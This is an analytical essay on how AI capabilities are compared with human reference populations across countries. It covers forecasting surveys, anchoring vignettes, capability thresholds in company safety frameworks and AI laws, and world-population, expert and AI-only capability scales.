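Optimism is harder to judge, partly because people can think AI is beneficial without expecting it soon. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that 80% of the students they questioned at Tsinghua and Peking universities expected AI to do more good than harm. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents educated in Asia gave higher median chances than those from North America of both extremely good outcomes (15% against 10%) and human extinction (10% against 5%).

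People in different countries may also hear different news about AI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* contrasts the intense American debate about when AGI will arrive with more cautious official statements in China. But American forecasts also reach Chinese readers. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine discussions of one such forecast in Chinese news media, blogs, forums and videos. Nine items can't show how many researchers saw these discussions or changed their minds because of them.

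A single survey could separate these causes by recruiting researchers with similar fields, seniority and publication records in several countries, then randomly varying the questions within each country.

| Possible cause | Change to the survey | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People sampled | Match researchers across countries | The gap shrinks after matching |
| Optimism | Also ask about fusion power and other technologies | The same country gives earlier dates for everything |
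| Information | Give half the same summary of current AI | The gap shrinks among those who read it |
| Translation | Give bilingual people either language | Their dates depend on the language |
| Reference point | Ask half about "human-level AI" and half about named tests | The gap shrinks for the named tests |

Suppose researchers in two countries give forecasts that differ by 11 years for "human-level AI" but by only 4 years for passing a fixed list of tests. The vague wording would then account for about 7 of the 11 years. Those 7 years might still be due to something other than nationality, such as whether people in a particular field assume that AI must control a robot. Asking the researchers what they had pictured would help identify the cause.

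Groups whose forecasts differ can still all be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the general public and people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Anchoring vignettes

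Survey researchers can correct for differences in how people use the same scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently ended seven decades of rule by one party. Respondents also rated how much say imaginary people had, based on short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. One imaginary person had no clean drinking water, couldn't vote and felt that nobody in government cared. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that person's. After the researchers used the vignette ratings to correct the self-ratings, the Chinese sample had less say than the Mexican one.

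The simplest version replaces each rating with its position among the same person's ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes rated z₁ < z₂ < z₃, a rating y becomes 1 if it is below z₁, 2 if it equals z₁, 3 if it lies between z₁ and z₂, and so on up to 7 if it is above z₃.

The same could be done with AI. Suppose researchers rate how close the best AI of 2030 will be to "human-level", from 1 to 10, and then rate three imaginary systems:

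- System A answers exam questions but can't finish a task that takes a person a day.
- System B finishes a week's programming but needs help when the instructions are unclear.
- System C runs a small online shop for a year without help.

| Researcher in | A | B | C | Best AI of 2030 | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 (between B and C) |
| Boston | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 (between B and C) |
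| Lagos | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 (level with B) |

The researchers in Seoul and Boston both expect something between B and C, but they seem to disagree because the researcher in Boston uses higher numbers. The researcher in Lagos gave the same rating as the one in Seoul but expects a weaker AI.

Dates can be used in a similar way. If two researchers both expect the system in vignette B in 2027 and the one in vignette C in 2030, but one expects "human-level AI" in 2028 and the other in 2045, they agree on when the described systems will arrive. They disagree about what to call human-level, or about what remains to be done after C. Vignettes of systems more advanced than C would help distinguish these two possibilities.

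The method assumes that people apply the scale to the vignettes in the same way as to the thing they are rating, and that they all understand each vignette the same way. The second assumption could fail for system C if running a small online shop involves much more paperwork in one country than in another. Researchers would also need to update the vignettes often, since a system that seems futuristic when they write the survey may be on sale by the time they publish the results.

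## Reference people in company safety policies and in law

AI companies and legislators have to decide when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. A badly chosen reference point could make them act too late or when there is little danger. Several companies set these capability thresholds partly by describing people, such as science graduates or their own engineers. Most laws rely on other triggers, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

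### The people in the policies

An AI company's safety policy typically lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, nine of them from American companies. The others are from Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from "top-tier international programs" could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of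 perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for weapons, but describes the person as a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model meets the framework's lower threshold for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

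Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* emphasizes resources more than education. Version 3.0, from September 2025, referred to "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold for weapons and to teams of AI researchers at Google in its threshold for automated research. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to an assessment and safeguards before a model's dangerous capabilities reach a critical level.

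### Yardsticks and potential attackers

These policies use reference people in two ways. OpenAI's research engineer is a standard of comparison, and a model reaches the threshold if it is as useful as the engineer. The novice is a potential attacker, and a model reaches the threshold if it helps the novice do something they couldn't otherwise do. The extra ability a person gains from using an AI is called uplift.

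| Company | Person described | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic technical background | Potential attacker |
| Anthropic | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Potential attacker |
| Anthropic | One of a few hundred leading specialists | Yardstick |
| Anthropic | Its own research staff | Yardstick |
| OpenAI | Novice with a basic relevant background | Potential attacker |
| OpenAI | Mid-career research engineer | Yardstick |
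| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Potential attacker |
| Google DeepMind | AI research teams at Google | Yardstick |

A yardstick should represent a level of ability, so a local description is usually a fault. If one company pictures a mid-career engineer in San Francisco and another pictures one in Hanoi, the same words could set different thresholds. But a description of potential attackers should match the people who might realistically attempt an attack, and they aren't a representative sample of humanity. Anthropic says it is concerned with teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. "Top-tier international programs" is a poor measure of skill, but it is a reasonable way to describe attackers if well-funded ones would hire from such programmes.

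Describing a more skilled person makes a yardstick harder for an AI to reach, but it makes a threshold about potential attackers easier to reach, because a skilled person needs less help. Suppose a harmful project requires 10 units of skill and an AI's help simply adds to the skill a person already has.

| Potential attacker | Skill without AI | Help needed from AI |
|---|---|---|
| No scientific training | 2 | 8 |
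| Science graduate | 5 | 5 |
| Recent PhD | 8 | 2 |
| Leading specialist | 10 | None |

An AI that adds 6 units would enable the graduate but not the untrained person. If the company tested it only on untrained people, it would wrongly conclude that the AI was safe to release. Real skills don't simply add up, since people need some knowledge to use good advice. But a company that tests people with less training than the likely attackers still risks acting too late.

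Using a company's own staff as a yardstick is defensible. The danger is that AI could speed up that company's research, so it makes sense to compare the AI with the people who do the research now. But two companies could reach different verdicts about equally capable models because one has better researchers.

Even one company can find this comparison difficult. An earlier Anthropic threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but this was becoming harder to establish. Anthropic (2026) said that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company was judging its own model against its own staff, so cultural differences can't have been the main problem.

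The policies also fix a date for the comparison. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic bases its specialist threshold on a world with only the best AI of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before. If ten successive models each added one unit of help, none would seem to add much, although the tenth would provide ten units more than the original tools.

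### What an undergraduate STEM degree means

The undergraduate degree is the credential in these thresholds that most obviously varies by country. An English science degree usually takes three years and is almost entirely in one subject. An American one usually takes four, but students may spend half or more of it outside their main subject. A Chinese degree also takes four years and includes compulsory political theory. India has long had three-year science degrees and four-year engineering degrees, and is adding a four-year option in science.

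These differences are small compared with the differences between subjects. A biology graduate in Manchester and one in Michigan have both worked in laboratories, while a software engineer in either place may never have used a pipette, yet all three have STEM degrees. A laboratory technician without a degree may have more relevant practical skills than a mathematics graduate. OpenAI's phrase "basic relevant technical background" is better in this respect, since it excludes irrelevant degrees and doesn't require a degree. But it is vaguer, so testers have more freedom to decide who counts.

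Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted about 3.6 million new STEM graduates in China in 2020, 2.6 million in India and 820,000 in the US, including those with higher degrees. The US accounted for about 12% of the three countries' total. If a model could help an ordinary STEM graduate to cause a catastrophe, tens of millions of people would have the necessary background, whichever country's degree Anthropic had in mind.

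To find out whether a model provides uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without it. OpenAI published such a study of GPT-4 in January 2024. Half of its 100 participants had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. With access to GPT-4, the experts' answers scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that experts benefit more. But testing two groups with very different training is more informative than testing a single group of "humans".

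A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices up to eight weeks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 who could use AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the true effect of AI access could be several percentage points in either direction. Much stronger models have come out since.

A finding that a model provides uplift is easier to apply in other countries than a finding that it doesn't. If a model gives dangerous help to science graduates in Boston, it has crossed the threshold, and nobody needs to repeat the study in Delhi before adding safeguards. If it doesn't help novices in Boston, it might still help people elsewhere who have more laboratory experience. Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but the participants may still differ from people elsewhere.

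Language could also affect how much uplift a model provides. OpenAI's baseline includes unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, but people who read little English could get less out of those tools. A model that explains English-language science in fluent Burmese may add more for a Burmese reader than for an American one. Testing only English speakers could therefore underestimate uplift, which is a better safety reason to recruit participants abroad than wanting to represent humanity.

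### Thresholds that don't describe a person

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do, without comparing it with anyone. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold. The company had already paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

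This example is important because the threshold had real consequences. Replacing American engineers with Korean ones would have made no difference, because the definition includes neither. People still have to judge which systems are "well-protected", but they can settle that by listing the systems.

OpenAI has since been changing its approach. In its August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it promised to extend the Preparedness Framework. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Safety cases could make any single threshold less important, but someone would still have to argue about who could misuse a model.

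Anthropic's threshold for AI research also has an alternative that doesn't mention people. A model can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If progress normally multiplies the effective resources behind AI by nine in a year, doubling the speed means multiplying them by 81 (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if progress stayed constant only because AI was offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so removing the reference person doesn't necessarily make a threshold easy to apply.

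On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* puts it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company favours perplexity as the shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

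perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower number.

Perplexity doesn't include a human baseline, so it can't show on its own how far a model is above people. In a 2022 experiment by Redwood Research, people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that comparison, AI became superhuman years before anyone thought it superintelligent. Perplexity also depends on the text, and a model might predict American web pages much better than Korean novels. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't propose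 where the limit should be or who would check it.

### What triggers legal duties

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the developer can contest this. The underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the reference population is other AI systems.

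The European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold counts only EU businesses because the law is meant to protect the EU market. Benchmarks could bring in human comparisons indirectly, but the criteria don't set a human level that a model must reach.

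California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One way a model can contribute to such an incident is by providing "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons. "Expert-level" refers to human ability, though the law doesn't specify whose experts it means.

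South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree applies safety duties to AI trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Act separately regulates "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of training compute. They require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

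Two American bills come closer to comparing AI with people in general. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

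| Law or bill | Human level | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None specified | Compute, comparison with other models, market reach |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons | Compute, revenue, harm |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None specified | Compute, field of use |
| China's generative AI rules | None specified | Public access, influence on opinion |
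| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Human performance in most domains | Compute |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence | Precursor traits |

The proposed definitions are the most exposed to the problem of local reference points. A court deciding whether an AI matched "human cognitive performance" would need to know which humans to test. The precursor traits could make that question less important, because the ban could apply before anyone had shown a system to be superintelligent. But these traits are already disputed, with the American magazine *Reason* arguing in November that the Sanders bill would criminalise AI that people use today.

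### Compute as a neutral trigger

Compute is a strong candidate for a culturally neutral measure, because an arithmetic operation is the same in every country and counting operations requires no exam, translation or human baseline. Developers can also estimate the total before training starts, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after some training. Regulators still need common rules about what to count, such as whether to include fine-tuning or the compute used to generate training data.

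The weakness of compute is that it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many, yet DeepSeek's model did better on most of the tests in the company's own comparison. The EU's compute presumption would cover the weaker model and not the stronger one.

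Compute thresholds also become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about 27 months (3.3 halvings). A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

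These weaknesses matter less if compute only determines which developers must test their models. A regulator could then base safeguards on the test results. It would also need a way to include small models with dangerous abilities, as the EU has with Annex XIII. OpenAI similarly uses both approaches. Its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, does.

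### Why jurisdictions disagree

Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's threshold but below California's, which is ten times as high. The size of the thresholds explains this legal difference, without any comparison between the model and a European or a Californian.

Politics can change the rules even when the technical threshold and a country's ideas of human ability stay the same, as happened in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California adopted the same threshold eight months later.

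International disputes don't follow the boundaries between educational cultures either. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China, India and France signed a joint declaration, but the US and Britain refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the British government cited concerns about national security and global governance.

Jurisdictions also disagree about which harms matter. The EU's code of practice treats "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations, as a systemic risk, but California's SB 53 doesn't include it in its list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework for California and EU law covers it. China's rules on public opinion protect the state's political authority as well as users, and require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". These differences are partly cultural, but they concern what a government wants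 to prevent, so an international human baseline wouldn't resolve them.

Tolerance for risk varies even among OpenAI's documents. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its framework for California and EU law includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk could therefore be serious under the second definition but not the first, even if everyone agreed about what the model could do.

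No documented disagreement between these jurisdictions appears to come from using different countries' people as the standard for AI. Such a dispute is still possible, especially over SB 53's "expert-level assistance". A developer and a prosecutor could also disagree about that term while considering only Californian experts, if a model's advice was as good as a typical professional's but worse than a leading specialist's.

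## Ways to build reference points that hold across countries

A term like "expert-level" can mean the same thing in California and South Korea only if people in both places measure it the same way. In the most ambitious proposal, Romero and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could do it, then measure how difficult a task an AI can do. Other approaches use expert panels, AI results alone, task descriptions, or samples from several countries.

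### Eighteen scales for what a task requires

The world-population scale builds on ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system for rating test questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities, such as paying attention, reasoning logically and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A puzzle about which of several overlapping categories exclude one another might be rated 4 for reasoning logically and 0 for working out what other people think.

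The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings on a sample of the questions agreed well with those of five human raters, though all five had worked on the paper.

An AI's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times in the test would cut that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability score unchanged. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other AI systems took the test.

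The ratings contain useful information about difficulty. The ADeLe Team reports that, given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, predictions based on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success 73–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both questions came from kinds of task that the prediction method had not seen.

The descriptions are criterion-referenced, but some of their content is culturally specific. The knowledge levels follow the stages of formal education, from elementary school to graduate study. The main schools of Sanskrit poetics count as graduate-level knowledge, though a literature student in Varanasi might study them earlier than one in Vermont. The scale for everyday knowledge covers what most people know "in a given society". Its examples for level 1 include knowing that a brownie is better as a dessert than as a starter, but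 a great many people have never seen a brownie.

### Levels based on the world's population

Zhou and colleagues wanted a step to mean the same on every scale. They looked at how many people reach each stage of education, using figures such as those from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They estimated that roughly a tenth as many people can answer at each step up the knowledge scales, and applied this ratio to all 18 scales as a rule of thumb.

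Romero and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with an estimate for each question. If p is the share of all people who would succeed, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B, the base, is the factor by which the number of successful people falls with each level. With B = 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that 10% can do is at level 1, and one that 1% can do is at level 2. (An earlier version of the formula adds half a level to everything, which leaves the gaps between tasks the same.)

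The level depends heavily on who counts as "all people". Suppose 1% of the world's population can do a task, but 20% of the students at one university can. The task's level would be −log₁₀(0.2), or about 0.7, if only the students were counted, instead of 2 for the whole world. An AI that could barely do the task would then seem to have a fairly common ability, even though it is rare worldwide.

### Using language models to estimate the missing people

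Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead start from tests with published human results and ask language models to estimate how everyone else would do. Their data come from five sources:

- PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, from 2009
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 10 and 14
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning puzzles
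- a two-minute reasoning test that 168,415 middle-aged and older adults took for UK Biobank, a British health study
- ReliabilityBench, for which 189 people in the US and Britain answered questions.

They use only questions that make sense without a picture. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links the length of his stride to the number of steps he takes per minute. Only 19% got it right. The language model receives the question, the answer, the pupils' success rate and a description of the pupils. It then estimates the success rate for a random person in the world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences. If it estimated 6%, the question's level would rise from about 0.7 to 1.2.

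Romero and colleagues gave five models up to 27 differently worded versions of each request. Comparing the answers shows whether they depend on the wording, but not whether they are right.

### How accurate the estimates are

The researchers tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They gave the models the results for one subgroup, such as women or pupils in one country, and had them predict the success rate of everyone who took the test.

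| Test | Average error, from best to worst model | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.92–0.98 |
| PISA | 0.09–0.11 | 0.76–0.83 |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.53–0.71 |

An error of 0.03 means the prediction was off by three percentage points on average. That is impressive, but ICAR was an easy case because about three quarters of its main sample lived in the United States, most were students, and each subgroup was part of the total that the model had to predict.

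A fair test also compares the models with making no adjustment at all. On ICAR, a subgroup's own success rate was within 0.07 of the full sample's, and the models roughly halved that error. On TIMSS, a single country's own rate had an average error of 0.13 and a correlation of 0.83. Two of the five models had slightly smaller errors and three had larger ones, while all five had lower correlations. These averages cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to prefer a model's estimate to the raw figure on international school tests.

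Small errors also matter more for hard tasks, because the scale is logarithmic. An estimate that is four percentage points too high hardly changes the level if the true share is 50%, but lowers it from 2 to 1.3 if the true share is 1%. The models may make smaller errors on very hard questions, but the errors would have to be much smaller to keep the level accurate.

The models disagreed widely in their estimates for the whole world, where there is no true figure to check against. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for humanity differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' by 43 to 45. Some difference is reasonable, since many adults have forgotten their school mathematics, but DeepSeek and the others can't all be close to the truth. Choosing a different model could change a question's level more than choosing a different country's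 pupils.

### Steps of different sizes

Romero and colleagues then checked whether a tenth as many people can succeed at each successive level. For each kind of demand, they selected the questions on which no other demand was higher. They plotted the average estimated difficulty at each level, using base 10, and fitted a straight line with slope m. The correct base is then B = 10^m, so a slope of 1 would confirm the assumed base of 10.

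| Kind of demand | Estimated base | Times fewer people who succeed at level 4 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 32 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

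If the base were 10, every figure in the last column would be 1,000. The figures differ, so an AI at level 4 for both attention and spatial reasoning would have matched a rare human ability in one and a common ability in the other. This is a good reason not to compare uncalibrated levels across abilities, whatever country the people come from.

The exact bases are much less certain, because they depend on the language models' estimates and because easy questions often far outnumber hard ones. For understanding other minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, as if harder questions were easier, probably because there were too few examples at levels 3 and 4. School tests also contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer, so the scale has the least human evidence at the top, where the strongest AI systems now belong.

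### Where the language models know the pupils

To find out why the models had done poorly on TIMSS, Romero and colleagues sorted countries into two clusters by how well the models had done on them. The better cluster consisted mostly of Western and English-speaking countries, including the US, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was about 0.59. In the other cluster, which included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, meaning the predictions gave almost no indication of which questions were relatively hard.

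Romero and colleagues grouped the countries by the models' performance, so some gap between the clusters was inevitable. Which countries fell into each cluster is more informative. They attribute the gap to cultural distance from the models' training data, but the cluster where the models did worse also included Finland, and Singapore teaches mathematics and science in English. Differences in what schools teach, and in what order, probably explain part of the gap.

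Differences between countries in which problems people find hard seriously distort a world scale, whatever their cause. Suppose 30% of Indonesian pupils can solve a problem about fractions and 10% can solve one about angles, because their schools teach fractions earlier. American pupils find the two equally hard, so a model based on the American pattern predicts 20% for both in Indonesia. The average is right, but the model puts both problems at level 0.7, when the fractions problem should be at about 0.5 and the angles problem at 1.0. An AI that could solve only the fractions problem would be rated too highly by Indonesian standards.

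The scale was meant to correct for narrow human samples, but it relies on models that contain the most information about the same narrow group. The cultural problem therefore moves from the test-takers to the instrument used to interpret their results. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western biases and that a supposedly universal scale could treat particular educational norms as the standard.

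### Whether the reference fixes only a unit

They reply to the charge of bias that the world's population only sets the unit. One could define a unit of length as the average human foot and use it to measure individual feet, tables and roads, without believing that the average foot is the right size. Similarly, they say, once the scale exists, evaluators can place AI systems or any group of people on it. PISA pupils, for example, might be above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge.

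If everyone uses the world's population as the unit, anyone who wants a higher standard can name a higher level. This is a good answer to people who object to the choice of population. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, and more than a third of it lives in India and China. Romero and colleagues note that this could make "human-level" easier for an AI to reach than a standard based on healthy, educated adults.

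The reply works less well against the TIMSS result. The first metre bar was about 0.2 millimetres shorter than intended because its designers had slightly misjudged the shape of the Earth. The error did no harm because it changed every length by the same proportion. But a model whose errors on fractions and angles run in opposite directions is more like a ruler with unevenly spaced marks, which changing the unit doesn't fix. Researchers who compare tests between countries call this a failure of invariance.

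Researchers could put the same questions to a few hundred adults in each of several countries where the predictions are poor, then correct the estimates or at least report how wrong they were. Even an imperfect scale has an advantage over an unspecified "human", because others can find and measure its errors.

### Ratings by experts

The OECD takes a simpler approach, based mainly on expert judgment. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, each with five levels. Six scales cover mental and social abilities, such as language, creativity and problem solving, and three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving web pages, and at level 5 an AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales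 could serve as a definition of human-level general intelligence.

Experts use test results where good tests exist and their own judgment elsewhere. The scales let an education ministry in Chile and a labour ministry in Japan describe AI in the same words and compare abilities that have no common test. In a later paper, the OECD (2026) uses the scales to work out which occupations are most exposed to AI that handles language and which to robots.

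But people can apply different standards even when they share a description. The OECD concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. To rate an AI at level 5 for social interaction, someone must also decide what good social behaviour is, and a frank reply that seems helpful in Amsterdam might seem rude in Osaka. The OECD could reduce this ambiguity by naming the group of people each scale compares AI with and publishing how far experts from different regions disagree.

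The OECD argues that a framework based on human abilities will stay useful as AI benchmarks become too easy, because those abilities change slowly. The framework may well last, but its ratings of AI go out of date quickly. The original ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024, before most of the progress on professional tasks and entrance exams.

### Scales built from AI results alone

Another way to avoid choosing a human population is to leave people out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

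score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together, as two chess players can be ranked through shared opponents.

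The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. These anchors are arbitrary, but they're the same in every country and don't use American graduates as a reference group.

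The index makes AI systems comparable with one another across companies, countries and years, but not with people. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute values on the index are "meaningless by themselves". Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, since not tying the index to an outside measure such as human working time lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

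When Ho and colleagues wanted to explain what a capability score meant, they had to bring people back. They fitted the equation

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with the horizon apparently in minutes. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on their original scale, which gives about three hours. The equation fitted well, but the three hours are those of METR's testers, so anyone who uses it also adopts METR's reference population.

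The choice of benchmarks also remains partly local. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If no widely used benchmark is in Amharic, a model's ability in Amharic won't affect its score. English and Chinese exam benchmarks correlate strongly, which suggests that a different selection would leave most rankings similar, but this is weaker evidence for languages with less text.

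The ADeLe Team objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and that one number can't explain what a model is good at. Epoch AI accepts that scores may shift slightly as it adds results. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. These are reasons to publish a profile alongside the index, but the index still serves its main purpose of showing how fast AI is improving.

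### Describing the task instead of the person

A criterion-referenced description can avoid both human percentiles and AI rankings. For example, a developer could claim that an AI lists every tenant obligation without error in at least 95 of 100 two-page Turkish rental contracts. Someone in Ankara or Toronto can repeat the test, and the result won't change if lawyers become better or worse.

Defining a level by a task and a standard, without comparison to people, makes the same performance comparable everywhere. But someone still has to choose the task, and one involving contracts in Turkish matters more in Turkey than elsewhere. A standard such as "without error" also needs a marking guide, whose writers may bring in local law or local ideas about what a tenant should know. The wording can also reintroduce human comparisons, as in ADeLe's scale for time, which is based on how long a "fully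 competent" person would need.

Separate descriptions don't add up to an overall level. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to convert the number of two-digit numbers someone can remember into a level of self-monitoring. They compare their own scale to horsepower, which lets people describe a mill and a light bulb in the same unit. Many decisions don't require such a conversion, though. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI can read chest X-rays doesn't need to combine that result with the AI's score in poetry.

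### Reporting several populations

Evaluators who want to compare an AI with humans can give the same tasks to samples of people in several countries and publish the AI's percentile in each. For example, they might report that the AI beats 70% of people in one country and 45% in another. This way, they don't have to choose one country to represent humanity.

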